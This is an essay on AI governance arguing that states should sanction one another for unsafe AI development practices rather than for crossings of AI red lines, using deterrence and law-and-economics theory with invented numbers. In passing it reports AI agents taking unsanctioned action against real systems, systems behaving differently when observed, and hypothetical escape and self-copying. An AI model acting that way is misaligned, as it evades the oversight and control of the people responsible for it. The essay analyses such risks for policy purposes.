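# Punishing unsafe AI development practices instead of punishing AI crossings

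## What an AI crossing is, and the case for penalizing risk instead

An AI red line is a limit that governments declare or agree on for what AI systems may do or what people may use them for, and it applies regardless of the benefits of breaking it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper on estimating the dangers of AI, compares it with the older arms control bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which rest on the claim that some risks call for a ban rather than careful management.

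The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign run by two civil society organizations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asks governments to agree on such limits, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. More than 300 public figures have signed it. The campaign doesn't endorse particular red lines and leaves the wording to scientists and diplomats, but it offers examples. One would forbid governments from giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, a principle the United States and China already accept. Another would forbid developers from building or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization. A third, which the campaign calls the termination principle, would forbid developing any system that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

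These examples bind different people. The nuclear line restricts a use of AI, so it binds generals and heads of government. The self-replication line restricts a behavior of the system itself. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares lines on behavior to the safeguards that keep nuclear plants from melting down and aircraft from failing in flight. In each case, the developer has to design against an event nobody wants.

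A crossing happens when an AI system does something a red line forbids, whether or not any government chose it. The red line against giving AI authority over nuclear weapons could be crossed only if an official decided to delegate that authority, but a system could copy itself to an outside server while its developer believed it was contained. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a milder precedent from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed that agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real systems. The survey also found that in these twenty jurisdictions, none of which has a leading AI developer of its own, existing prohibitions address what a person or company does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. The law in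 those places therefore mostly addresses crossings that somebody chose.

### Deterrence by punishment and the missing choice

To deter a state is to discourage it from an act it might otherwise want to commit. *What Deters and Why*, a 2018 RAND Corporation study, describes two ways of doing this. Deterrence by denial means making the act likely to fail, as when a country stations enough troops on a border to stop an invasion. Deterrence by punishment means threatening penalties afterwards, even if the act succeeds. These penalties can be military, but they can also be economic sanctions or diplomatic exclusion.

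Applied to AI red lines, deterrence by punishment takes the form of a crossing penalty, a sanction that other states impose on a state in response to a crossing. For the threat to work, the threatened government has to know of it, believe it, and hold back because the forbidden act now looks worse than another option. The RAND study emphasizes this comparison and how the threatened leaders see it, because a threat that impresses the side making it may not move the other side. If no official is deciding whether the crossing will happen, the threat cannot deter it.

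Threatening the AI system itself may not help. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory write that deterrence needs an adversary able to perceive threats, weigh costs and change course to avoid punishment. They doubt that a highly capable AI outside human control would respond this way, and think that sanctions, legal liability and even force might lose their effect on it. They say such a system may be unlikely to emerge in the near term, so their warning concerns an extreme case. Still, in that case penalties could be counted on to influence only the humans around the system.

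Its influence depends on what those humans decided. Crossings divide roughly into those a government ordered, those it knowingly risked and those it could not have foreseen.

- **Ordered.** A head of government connects an AI system to the nuclear launch chain and gives it the authority to fire. The government chose the forbidden act itself, and a crossing penalty is aimed at exactly that choice.
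- **Knowingly risked.** Testers report that a new system can copy itself to other computers. The government lets the developer continue without stronger containment, because a rival is close behind, and the system later escapes. Nobody wanted the escape, but officials knew that it could happen and accepted the chance. A crossing penalty can influence them only if they think ahead to a sanction that may never come.
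- **Unforeseeable.** The developer ran every test that specialists knew of, the government had required those tests, and the system then did something that none of them had revealed. Officials had no warning on which to act differently, so the threat of a penalty could not have prevented the event.

Governments that risk a crossing will have good reason to call it unforeseeable if it happens, and outsiders will find it hard to contradict them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarizes a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, where participants reported that advanced systems had already been seen to act differently when they knew they were being observed. A government could therefore say truthfully that its tests had shown nothing, but not that it had no idea the tests might miss something, since experts had publicly warned governments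 that they might. In most realistic cases, officials can foresee the risk but seldom the particular event.

### A careless state and an unlucky one

That suggests penalizing what officials can foresee and control. Safety practices are the steps a developer takes, and its government requires, to make a crossing less likely. They include testing a system before release, containing it during tests, monitoring it, securing it against theft, and letting outsiders review the work. A practice penalty is a sanction that states impose on another state for unsafe practices, whether or not a crossing has happened.

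Suppose two states have advanced AI industries. State A requires almost nothing of its developers. They skip tests to save time and run powerful systems on computers connected to the internet, but nothing goes wrong. State B requires thorough testing, isolates dangerous systems and admits outside inspectors, but one of its systems still escapes and copies itself. A penalty for crossings would punish only State B, while a penalty for unsafe practices would punish only State A.

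The example is deliberately extreme, and some invented numbers show how often it would arise. Suppose A's practices carry a 10 percent chance of a crossing in any year and B's carry a 1 percent chance, independently of each other. The chance that only B has a crossing is 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.9 percent, and the chance that only A has one is 0.10 × 0.99, or 9.9 percent. When exactly one state has a crossing, it is therefore B, the more careful state, about one time in twelve. That error rate is tolerable, but it rises quickly as the states' risks become more alike. If A ran only twice B's risk, the careful state would be the one punished about one time in three. The bigger problem is that neither state has a crossing in about 89 years out of 100, and in all of those years A goes unpunished for running ten times B's risk.

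Criminal law has a similar puzzle. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), David Lewis imagines two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with the same malice and the same care. Dee hits and Dum misses. Lewis asks why the law treats Dee as a murderer but gives Dum only a short prison term, when both were equally wicked and equally dangerous. Punishing success more harshly has no special deterrent effect, because "attempters make no separate choice about whether to succeed," so the law can discourage killings only by discouraging attempts. One reply is that success is a sign of a more determined attempt. Lewis grants that it is some evidence, but thinks it unjust for a court to treat one unreliable clue as conclusive when it could consider the other evidence.

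The same reasoning supports penalizing unsafe practices. A government doesn't choose whether its gamble succeeds, and a crossing is only one clue to how carefully it behaved. If anything, punishing by outcome is harder to defend for A and B than for Lewis's Dee and Dum. It treats Dee and Dum unequally even though they took equal risks. B took less risk than A, so when B is unlucky, a crossing penalty falls on the government that behaved better.

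Lewis also gives the best defense of punishing outcomes. He suggests thinking of the existing law as a lottery in which every attempted murderer gets the same sentence, a chance of the severe punishment, and receives that punishment if the victim dies. On this view Dee and Dum do get equal treatment, since each faced the same odds when he fired. A crossing penalty likewise gives each state a risk of punishment that matches the risk it imposes on everyone else. In the invented example, A is ten times as likely as B to be punished, so A has ten times the reason to worry. Lewis points out that a criminal court doesn't have to work out how large the risk was, because the outcome of the crime already imposes the punishment with exactly the right odds. The same is true of a crossing penalty, whereas a practice penalty needs somebody to judge how dangerous a state's practices are.

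Lewis thought the lottery was probably unjust but admitted that he could not explain why. A plainer objection for AI, which has little to do with justice, is that the lottery punishes developers only after the disaster that the penalty exists to prevent. Courts can still punish a murderer after the murder, but after the worst crossings, in which people lose control of a system and cannot regain it, there may be no government able to punish anyone. The OECD site's article, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, reaches a similar view from the regulator's side. It argues that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behavior that leads to irreversible loss of control, and proposes requiring developers to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the lines.

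### The argument in six premises

The proposal is that states should penalize one another for unsafe AI practices instead of waiting to penalize crossings. It concerns crossings that nobody ordered. A government that orders one has made the choice that a crossing penalty presupposes, and nothing said so far tells against punishing it. For the rest, the argument needs six premises:

1. A government that did not choose a crossing still chose how much risk to allow.
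2. A penalty on risk can give a government the same incentive as a penalty on harm.
3. A moderate penalty that is likely to follow is more believable than a ruinous one.
4. The penalty can outweigh what a government hopes to gain from racing ahead in AI.
5. Outsiders can judge the risk from a state's safety practices.
6. Some state or international body has the right to impose the penalty and is willing to do so.

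The claim that governments choose how much risk to allow (premise 1) looks strong. A government with authority over its developers decides what to require of them, even if it requires nothing. Many governments have required little so far. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and none outside the European Union has a binding requirement that developers evaluate their models. Those jurisdictions host no leading developer, however. The premise applies most directly to the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest systems.

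Premise 2, that the two penalties are equivalent, also looks strong, at least in theory, because the expected penalty is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of suffering it.

Premise 3, on moderate penalties, is plausible, and writers on AI deterrence have given reasons to doubt severe ones. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, notes that enforcement might in extreme cases require military force, which leaders might be unwilling to commit to. It adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI programs would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticizes a proposal under which the United States and China would threaten to sabotage each other's dangerous AI projects. It finds the threats questionable and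 the red lines unclear and hard to monitor. Milder penalties may avoid the problem with threats, but they would not make the red lines clearer.

The next premise, that the penalty can outweigh the gains from racing, looks doubtful. It is also hard to combine with the previous premise, because a smaller penalty is more credible but deters less. Governments that expect a decisive advantage from AI may accept a moderate sanction to get it. At the London meeting that The Future Society summarized, participants expected governments and companies to get around the lines by invoking national security and the need to win the AI race.

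Judging risk from practices (premise 5) is also shaky. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, even "meaningful uplift," a phrase used for AI help with biological weapons, lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. The article on the OECD site concludes that developers "probably" cannot prove that their present systems will stay within a red line. A foreign government with less access would find this even harder, although it might be able to tell A from B without putting a number on either.

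The last premise looks weakest. The Global Call for AI Red Lines acknowledges that no single authority could enforce its lines worldwide. It proposes a treaty, national regulators and an international inspection body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under its proposal, governments would penalize violators within their own borders, but it names nobody who would penalize a government. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that argues for cooperation over competition in advanced AI, found few concrete proposals for enforcement against major powers and fell back on severe economic sanctions, the baseline in other fields.

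## When a penalty on risk does the work of a penalty on harm

According to premise 2, a penalty on risk can give a government the same incentive as a penalty on harm. Economists who study law have compared the two penalties since the 1960s, mostly for polluters, drivers and manufacturers, and find them equivalent under a few conditions. States fail to meet most of them, and most of these failures weaken a crossing penalty more than a practice penalty.

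The theory starts from the expected penalty. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, trace the analysis to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and its revival to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offense against the punishment and the chance of conviction. If inspectors catch only some offenders, the fine must be larger to make up for those who escape, so the right fine is the harm divided by the chance of detection. Suppose a factory's illegal discharge does $1,000 of damage and inspectors catch one discharge in five. A $5,000 fine then makes the expected penalty $1,000 per discharge, so the factory will discharge only when doing so is worth more to it than the damage.

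The same reasoning applies to accidents. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The authorities can fine the company for using the tank, or they can wait and fine it if the tank ruptures. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that, in principle, "either approach can achieve optimal deterrence" if the expected fine for using the tank equals the harm it causes on average and the expected fine for a rupture equals the actual harm.

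### Deriving the equivalence

For AI crossings, let *p* be the probability of a crossing over one year, *H* the harm a crossing does to other states, and *q* the chance that those states trace it to its source and punish it.

A practice penalty charges a state for the risk it runs, so each year it costs the state

*p* × *H*.

A crossing penalty of size *F* costs the state nothing unless a crossing happens and others punish it. The chance of both in a given year is *p* × *q*, so the expected penalty is

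*p* × *q* × *F*.

The two deter equally if *p* × *q* × *F* = *p* × *H*. Dividing both sides by *p* × *q* gives

*F* = *H* ÷ *q*.

The crossing probability *p* has dropped out of the penalty on crossings, which is the arithmetic behind Lewis's remark that the outcome of a crime imposes punishment with the right odds. The size of a penalty on unsafe practices still depends on *p*.

A government weighs the cost of extra care against the penalty that care would avoid. If the care lowers the crossing probability from *p*₁ to *p*₂, it reduces a practice penalty by (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *H* a year. It reduces the average yearly payment under a crossing penalty of *H* ÷ *q* by the same amount. Under either penalty, the government is better off taking extra care whenever that care costs less than the expected harm it prevents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of accident law by an economist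 at Harvard Law School, argues similarly that someone who must pay for all the harm he causes will choose the level of care that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm.

The equivalence depends on four assumptions about the government facing the crossing penalty:

- It estimates its own crossing probability correctly.
- It is indifferent to risk, so that a 1 percent chance of losing $10 trillion troubles it exactly as much as a certain loss of $100 billion.
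- It can pay *F*.
- It expects others to punish a crossing with the same probability *q* that they used to set *F*.

### An invented example

The numbers here are invented and only show relative sizes. Suppose that careless AI development has a 1 percent chance per year of leading to a crossing, that careful development has a 0.1 percent chance, and that a crossing would do $10 trillion of harm to other states. A practice penalty equal to the expected harm is then $100 billion a year for careless development and $10 billion for careful development, so a government that takes care saves $90 billion a year in penalties.

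The equivalent crossing penalty is $10 trillion if other states are certain to trace the crossing and punish it, but punishment is unlikely to be certain. If they have an even chance of establishing where the system came from, and then an even chance of agreeing to act, *q* is one in four and the crossing penalty has to be $40 trillion. No state could pay that from a year's output, since the United States, the largest economy, produces a little over $30 trillion. The practice penalty for careless development would be about a third of one percent of American annual output.

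A person who cannot pay for the harm he might do has too little reason to avoid doing it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Shavell illustrates it with a firm that has $100,000 of assets and releases pollution with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The firm could pay a $10,000 tax on the risk but only a tenth of the harm, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason for caution.

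For a state, the limit depends less on its assets than on how much other states can make it suffer before it retaliates or leaves the agreement. Suppose the worst sanctions others could impose on a major power would cost it $1 trillion in total (again an invented number). The table shows how much of the incentive remains.

| Invented example | Careless state, per year | Careful state, per year | Saved by taking care |
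|---|---|---|---|
| Practice penalty | $100 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion |
| Expected crossing penalty, *F* = $40 trillion, *q* = 1/4 | $100 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion |
| Expected crossing penalty, *F* limited to $1 trillion, *q* = 1/4 | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $2.25 billion |

With the limit, the crossing penalty provides one-fortieth as much incentive as the practice penalty. The practice penalty is well under the limit, so it keeps its full effect.

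These penalties are set to match the harm. A penalty meant only to deter can be smaller, because it has to outweigh only what the government gains from carelessness. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of an act that brings a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. A sanction of 50 is enough to deter the act if it is certain to be imposed, but a sanction imposed only when the harm occurs has to be 500. In the invented AI example, each $1 billion a year that a government gains from carelessness requires a crossing penalty of about $440 billion, so a penalty limited to $1 trillion could offset gains of no more than $2.25 billion a year. Race pressure could easily make the gains larger than that.

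Holding governments responsible, and not only the companies that build the systems, already reduces the problem. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, as when a court makes an employer pay for an employee's accident. Shavell gives two reasons for it: the employer may understand the danger better and can control the employee's conduct, and the employer has more money at stake. Governments clearly have more money at stake than AI companies, and they can control what those companies do. But a small fraction of $10 trillion would ruin even the richest company, and in the example a superpower could not pay the full penalty either.

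### Shavell's four factors, applied to states

In a 1977 paper, the economist Donald Wittman described a general choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. A traffic officer who enforces a speed limit monitors an input to road accidents, while a court that hears a claim after a collision responds to an output. In AI development, safety practices are the inputs and a crossing is the output of concern.

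*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, 1984) lists four factors that determine whether it is better to make people pay for harm or to regulate their conduct beforehand. One is whether they can pay for the harm, which the example has already covered. The others are who knows more about the risk, how likely the responsible party is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

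Shavell's rule is that the less the authorities know about a danger compared with the person creating it, the later they should step in. Officials who have no idea how likely someone is to step on an exposed live wire will find it easier to punish an injury than to set the right fine for leaving the wire there. A foreign government is in roughly that position. The developer knows which tests it skipped and what the others found, and its own government can demand to know, but other governments mostly cannot. This factor is the best argument for the crossing penalty.

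**The chance of escape.** Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives several reasons why victims may never sue, including that the harm is hard to trace, appears only after a long delay, or is spread so widely that nobody finds a lawsuit worthwhile. An AI crossing could have all three features. If a system copies itself across servers in a dozen countries, investigators may be unsure who built it, especially if thieves stole and changed it before it escaped. Even when the evidence is clear, the responsible state's allies may refuse to join in a punishment. After the worst crossings, no government could punish anyone, so the probability of punishment *q* is zero and no penalty *F* can deter.

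States can't make up for a low chance of punishment with a larger fine, as Becker's work suggests, when a crossing causes a catastrophe. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a government can save money on policing by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more, without changing the expected penalty. That works only until the fine reaches the most an offender can pay. A fine large enough for a catastrophe would already exceed that limit, so states would have to raise the chance of punishment instead, which they control poorly.

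Liability for harm costs less to run than a penalty on unsafe practices, because courts act only after an accident. In the invented example, a state that develops AI carelessly would have a crossing about once a century, and other states would punish one about every 400 years. A practice penalty requires inspections every year, in laboratories that governments regard as secret. The inspections might still cost little compared with the harm they prevent, but the loss of secrecy could matter more to a government than the expense, and it is hard to put a price on.

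Sanctions also have costs. Polinsky and Shavell treat a fine as nearly free to society, because the money only changes hands, and a prison term as expensive. Sanctions between states are often more like prison than fines, since a government that cuts off trade with another hurts its own exporters. Garoupa and Obidzinski's *The Scope of Punishment* finds that, in a simple model where offenders are indifferent to risk, penalties for acts and penalties for harm deter equally well, but penalizing acts means punishing more people. In the invented example, other states would impose a practice penalty on the careless state 400 times as often as a crossing penalty, at one four-hundredth of the size. The average cost is the same, but a coalition has to hold together every year to impose the small penalties and only once to impose the large one.

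That comparison assumes the state remains careless. If the practice penalty applied only to careless states and deterred them all, it would never be imposed. A penalty on every crossing would still occasionally fall on states that had done everything right.

Shavell thinks liability suits ordinary accidents, such as a man cutting down a tree that hits his neighbor's garage, while hazards to health and the environment call for direct rules. The man knows his tree better than any official could, can probably pay for the garage, and can be identified as responsible. Shavell's examples of hazards that need direct rules include nuclear accidents, widespread exposure to asbestos, and drugs with harmful side effects. A serious AI crossing belongs with these because the developer might be unable to pay for the harm or might escape liability. The comparison is weakest on knowledge, because regulators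 of drugs and reactors can draw on an expert understanding of the danger that nobody yet has for advanced AI.

### Leaders who leave office and leaders who see no danger

Shavell worked out his factors for companies and individuals. Crossing penalties are weaker still against governments, partly because leaders leave office. A leader who oversees careless development through a four-year term has, on the invented numbers, about a 4 percent chance of seeing a crossing before the term ends. That low chance alone doesn't break the equivalence, which already allows for a small chance of a huge penalty. But crossing penalties deter a leader less when the risk outlasts the term. A system that a careless laboratory trains this year may escape in three years, and other governments may need several more to investigate and agree on sanctions. By then the people who accepted the risk may have retired,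 leaving their successors to face the penalty.

If half of the expected penalty for this year's carelessness falls after today's leaders leave office, and they care only about their time in office, the crossing penalty must double to keep its effect. With *q* at one in four, that raises it from $40 trillion to $80 trillion. Other states can impose a practice penalty while the leaders who tolerated the practices are still in office, although slow negotiations could reduce this advantage.

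Leaders may also underestimate the danger. A crossing penalty influences them only through their own estimate of *p*, which determines how likely they think they are to suffer it. Suppose officials think careless development has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a crossing, when the true figure is 1 percent, and that careful development is ten times safer. Even if the penalty were payable and punishment certain, they would expect taking care to save $9 billion a year, when the real figure is $90 billion. Other states would have to multiply the crossing penalty by ten to make up the difference, and no penalty would influence officials who think a crossing is impossible.

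A practice penalty avoids this problem because the states imposing it use their own estimate of *p*. Leaders who consider that estimate absurd still face the penalty. Shavell describes a similar case where only the authorities know that an insecticide causes cancer. Threatening to punish users for the resulting cancers would do little, so the authorities might do better to restrict the insecticide. He points out that they could instead tell people about the danger, which would make early intervention unnecessary. That remedy is less reliable between rival powers, because a government whose AI program is called too dangerous by a competitor has an obvious reason to suspect the competitor's motives.

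In one version of Shavell's model, the harm from an accident has two parts, one that only the party causing the accident knows and one that only the regulator knows. Regulation does better than liability when the regulator's part is much larger than the party expects. If the party instead overestimates the danger, that makes up for some of the weakness of liability. A government terrified of losing control of AI would therefore need a smaller threat than the formula implies, but it would probably be careful even without one.

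The right penalty also depends on a government's attitude to risk. A cautious finance ministry might fear a 1 percent chance of losing $10 trillion far more than a certain loss of $100 billion, so the formula *H* ÷ *q* would set its penalty higher than necessary. Polinsky and Shavell count this in favor of penalizing acts, which can achieve the same deterrence with smaller sanctions and so with less exposure to a ruinous loss. Becker observed that people who prefer risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a harsher sentence, so a government that has staked its future on winning a race might disregard a distant catastrophe but still mind a yearly penalty.

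### What a crossing penalty does better

The first argument for the crossing penalty is that its formula doesn't include *p*. States imposing it need to know how much harm the crossing did, which they can measure afterwards, and how often such crossings go unpunished. They don't need a theory of which practices are safe. A treaty that lists required tests, by contrast, may be out of date before governments finish negotiating it.

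A crossing penalty also gives a state a reason to act on information that only it has. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court can hardly observe this, so it cannot include it in the legal standard of care, but a driver who must pay for any accident has a reason to look. Inspectors of AI laboratories would similarly struggle to see whether an engineer follows up an odd result, or whether staff feel free to report that a safeguard has stopped working. A government that faced only a practice penalty could therefore require the visible precautions and neglect the rest. It might also allow more experiments, each properly tested, unless the estimate of risk counted how many there were. A government that expected to be penalized for every crossing would have a reason to attend to both the hidden precautions and the number of experiments.

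Finally, a crossing is evidence that the state was careless. In the invented numbers, careless development is ten times as likely as careful development to produce a crossing. If outsiders at first think a state equally likely to be careless or careful, a crossing raises the probability that it was careless to 91 percent. If they at first put that probability at 10 percent, a crossing raises it to 53 percent. So a state with a good record could have a crossing and outsiders would still see an almost even chance that it had been careful.

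A year without a crossing lowers the probability that a developer is careless only from 50 percent to about 49.8 percent. Crossings are informative but rare, so governments that wait for them will usually have to act without evidence from outcomes. After a crossing, investigators may be able to read test records and question staff. Lewis's objection to treating one unreliable clue as conclusive applies here, because the crossing gives outsiders a reason to look for better evidence and perhaps the leverage to obtain it.

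### Using both penalties

One way to combine the penalties is to punish a state after a crossing only if an investigation finds that it had been careless, as under the negligence rule in accident law. A careful state that was unlucky then goes unpunished, but the penalty has to be almost as large. In the invented example, with *q* at one in four, the penalty on a careless state would have to be $36 trillion instead of $40 trillion to make care worth $90 billion a year.

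Another way is to enforce rules on practices in advance and keep the threat of a penalty after harm. In the United States, for example, manufacturers must test a new drug before the Food and Drug Administration licenses it, and patients can still sue if it injures them. Shavell's model shows when the combination helps. In the model, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the party. Each party knows how much harm its own accident would cause, but the regulator knows only the range and has to set the same requirement for everyone. With no liability, the regulator does best by requiring each party to spend $86.12 on care.

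How much liability changes that requirement depends on how well liability works. If each party has $80,000 and victims sue after 90 percent of accidents, liability alone does better than regulation alone. Using both is better still, and the best requirement falls to $70 because the more dangerous parties will spend more than that to avoid being sued. With assets of $70,000 and lawsuits after 65 percent of accidents, the best requirement is $76. With assets of $60,000 and lawsuits after 50 percent of accidents, regulation alone is best.

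In that last case, a party could still pay 60 percent of the largest possible harm and had an even chance of facing a claim. Both figures are much lower in the invented AI example, where the penalty covers a tenth of the harm and has a one in four chance of being imposed. Shavell's parties are not states, so his figures are only a rough guide here, but they suggest that nearly all the deterrence against a catastrophic crossing would have to come from the penalty on unsafe practices.

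Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar combination. They concentrate on uncertainty about the legal standard, and set aside Shavell's assumptions that injurers might be unable to pay or might escape a lawsuit. In their model a firm chooses its precautions before it knows how much care a court will demand. This uncertainty encourages carelessness, because the court might not hold the firm liable, but also excessive care, because each extra precaution makes a finding of negligence less likely. Either effect can be the stronger one. They give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of a field where the proper standard is very uncertain. Governments today are at least as uncertain about what others would consider adequate care in AI after a crossing.

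A safety requirement set in advance can correct some of liability's failures. Kolstad and his coauthors conclude, surprisingly, that the requirement should be lower when liability is also in place than it would be on its own. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, treat the claim that the combination corrects these failures as a conjecture and set out to complete the argument. Kolstad and his coauthors allow one exception: if nobody expects a judgment after an accident, the safety requirement should be at its full level. The worst AI crossings come close to that case. If negotiators accepted weaker rules on practices because there was also a penalty for crossings, they would be relying on a threat that other states could not carry out.

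*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to combine liability with regulation, one that doesn't depend on legal uncertainty. When money cannot fully compensate victims, as when they die or are seriously injured, a negligence rule alone is inefficient, and combining it with regulation may be the best policy. The argument concerns victims who can also reduce their own exposure to danger. Other states can do this by protecting their networks against an escaped system, although they may be able to do little about the most serious crossings.

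The crossing penalty is more useful when the harm is modest. Suppose a system copies itself to an outside server, engineers shut it down within a week, and the escape does $2 billion of damage to other states. Even if states punish only one such crossing in four, the penalty needed is $8 billion, which a large state could pay. A small escape also gives other states evidence about how the state would handle a more dangerous system, and so a reason to look more closely before anything worse happens. But a state that expects to pay $8 billion for admitting the escape has a strong reason to hide it, which would deprive other states of that evidence. A crossing penalty for minor incidents would therefore probably need a large discount for governments that report them promptly.

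## Schelling on threats that carry only a probability

Judged by expected penalty, a small chance of a severe punishment can be interchangeable with a certain mild one. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, asked when that holds for threats between governments. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he gives two reasons to threaten a punishment that may never come. The government making the threat expects to lose less if the threat fails, and the threat can be believable even when no sane leader would choose to carry out the punishment. The first reason applies fairly well to AI, and the second only in part.

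### The smallest threat that works

Schelling calls a threat to punish with some probability below one a fractional threat. He analyzes such threats with a game in which one player makes a threat and the other, the target, decides whether to defy it. Each player's payoffs are on that player's own scale, so one player's payoffs can't be added to the other's.

| Outcome | Threatener gets | Target gets |
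|---|---|---|
| Target complies | 1 | 0 |
| Target defies, threatener does nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Target defies, threatener punishes | −*Y* | −*X* |

Without a threat the target defies, because 1 is better than 0. Now suppose the threatener will punish defiance with probability π. On average, defying gives the target

(1 − π) × 1 − π × *X*.

The target does better to comply if this is less than zero, which happens when

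π > 1 ÷ (1 + *X*).

If the punishment leaves the target at −4, any probability above 20 percent is enough to deter it. At 25 percent, defiance is worth 0.75 − 1, or −0.25. At 10 percent, it is worth 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5, and the target goes ahead.

The *X* in this formula is where the punished target ends up after losing whatever it gained by defying the threat. But a state that has built a stronger AI industry by skipping safety tests will probably keep that industry after it is sanctioned. If a sanction does 4 units of harm and leaves a gain of 1 in place, the target ends up at −3, and the probability of the sanction has to exceed one in four to deter it.

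Schelling points out that π can also be read as the size of the punishment. The threatener can promise a fifth of the punishment for certain instead of a one in five chance of all of it, and the arithmetic is the same. In the example, the full punishment moves the target's payoff from 1 to −4, a loss of 5, and a fifth of that loss equals the gain from defying. On this reading, threatening a probability is useful when the only punishment available is too large and cannot be divided. Someone who has a grenade but would prefer tear gas can threaten a small chance of throwing the grenade.

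It isn't obvious why a threatener should want a smaller threat. A promise that is too generous wastes money when it works, but an excessive threat that works costs nothing, because nobody has to carry it out. Schelling's answer is that threats sometimes fail. The threatener may have misjudged what the target cares about, or the message may not have arrived, or the target may be unable to comply. If *P* is the chance of failure for any such reason, the threatener can expect

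(1 − *P*) − *P* × π × *Y*.

Suppose *P*, the chance that the threat fails, is 20 percent and the threatener loses 10 by punishing (both numbers are invented). A threat of certain punishment is then worth 0.8 − 2, or −1.2, which is worse than making no threat. A threat to punish with a probability π just above 20 percent is worth about 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4. The threatener should therefore choose the smallest π that still deters. If *P* rises above one in three, no threat is worth making.

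Crossing penalties are unusually likely to fail in this way. A government can take the threat seriously, require every reasonable precaution and still have a system escape, and the other states must then either impose the penalty or let it lapse. By contrast, a government can nearly always comply with a demand to require outside testing.

The advice to choose the smallest effective threat depends on a simplification, as Schelling acknowledges. His model assumes that any sufficient threat will deter some targets and no available threat will deter the rest, like burglars who steal for money and burglars who steal for fun. If burglars' motivation instead varies by degrees, each increase in the chance of arrest deters a few more of them. Governments' motivation probably varies by degrees too, and other states can only guess how much each government expects to gain from carelessness. A penalty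 set at the calculated minimum would fail to deter any government that wanted the gain slightly more than outsiders thought, so a cautious coalition would set a higher one.

Schelling also considers threats that go off by mistake. A watchdog that bites trespassers may bite the mail carrier. Let the threatener punish a compliant target with probability *a* × π, where *a* measures how badly the threat misfires. Ignoring other failures, the threat is worth making only if

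(1 − *a*π) − *a*π*Y* > 0.

With *Y* at 10 and π at 20 percent, the left side is 0.78 for a dog that bites the innocent a tenth as often as trespassers, so the dog is well worth keeping. If it bites the innocent half as often as trespassers, the left side falls to −0.1 and the dog is no longer worth keeping. With a penalty for unsafe practices, a misfire means inspectors wrongly judge a careful state to be careless. Schelling counts only the threatener's losses, but misjudgments also weaken the target's reason to comply. A government that expects sanctions whatever it does has nothing to gain by paying for better tests.

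### Why a moderate threat is easier to believe

Schelling assumes in his model that the threatener will carry out its threat. Real governments have to convince their targets that they will, even though punishing a target that has already defied them leaves them worse off by *Y* than doing nothing. They need some other reason to punish, such as wanting their next threat to be taken seriously.

Suppose the threatener values its reputation at 3. It would not impose the full punishment, because it would lose 10 by doing so, but it would impose one a fifth as large and lose 2. This is the simplest argument for premise 3 of the case for practice penalties, that a moderate penalty likely to follow is more believable than a ruinous one.

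The two readings of π differ here. A one in five chance of the full punishment has the same average cost as a fifth of it for certain, but if the lottery result is to punish, the threatener faces the whole cost of 10 and wants to back out. A lottery adds no credibility if the threatener can ignore the result. Schelling also notes that lowering the probability reduces the expected cost to both sides in the same proportion, while shrinking the punishment need not. A coalition can choose sanctions that hurt the target much more than they hurt its own exporters.

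States can impose most peaceful penalties in small amounts. They can restrict some chip exports and allow others, exclude a country from one research program, or raise a tariff by a few points, so they don't need to threaten a small chance of total economic exclusion. The case for a practice penalty is stronger if the penalty is a mild sanction that reliably follows unsafe practices than if it is a small chance of a severe one.

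### Threats that nobody fully controls

The punishment nuclear powers fear from each other is war, which is hard to divide into smaller punishments and would ruin the state that started it. Schelling says a government should usually threaten that it *will* act, because a government that says it *may* act admits it is still free to do nothing. If the opponent defies the threat and the government does nothing, the opponent learns that the government prefers not to act.

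Schelling describes a "threat that leaves something to chance", whose outcome neither side fully controls. When an aggressive move leads both sides to put their forces on alert, war becomes more likely through a false alarm, an officer's panic or a misunderstanding. The threatened side may doubt that its rival would choose war but still worry that one will start. Schelling compares the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper as people walk down it. If two opponents are roped together, one can slip and pull both over. Brinkmanship means deliberately creating this kind of shared risk, which the other side can reduce by giving way.

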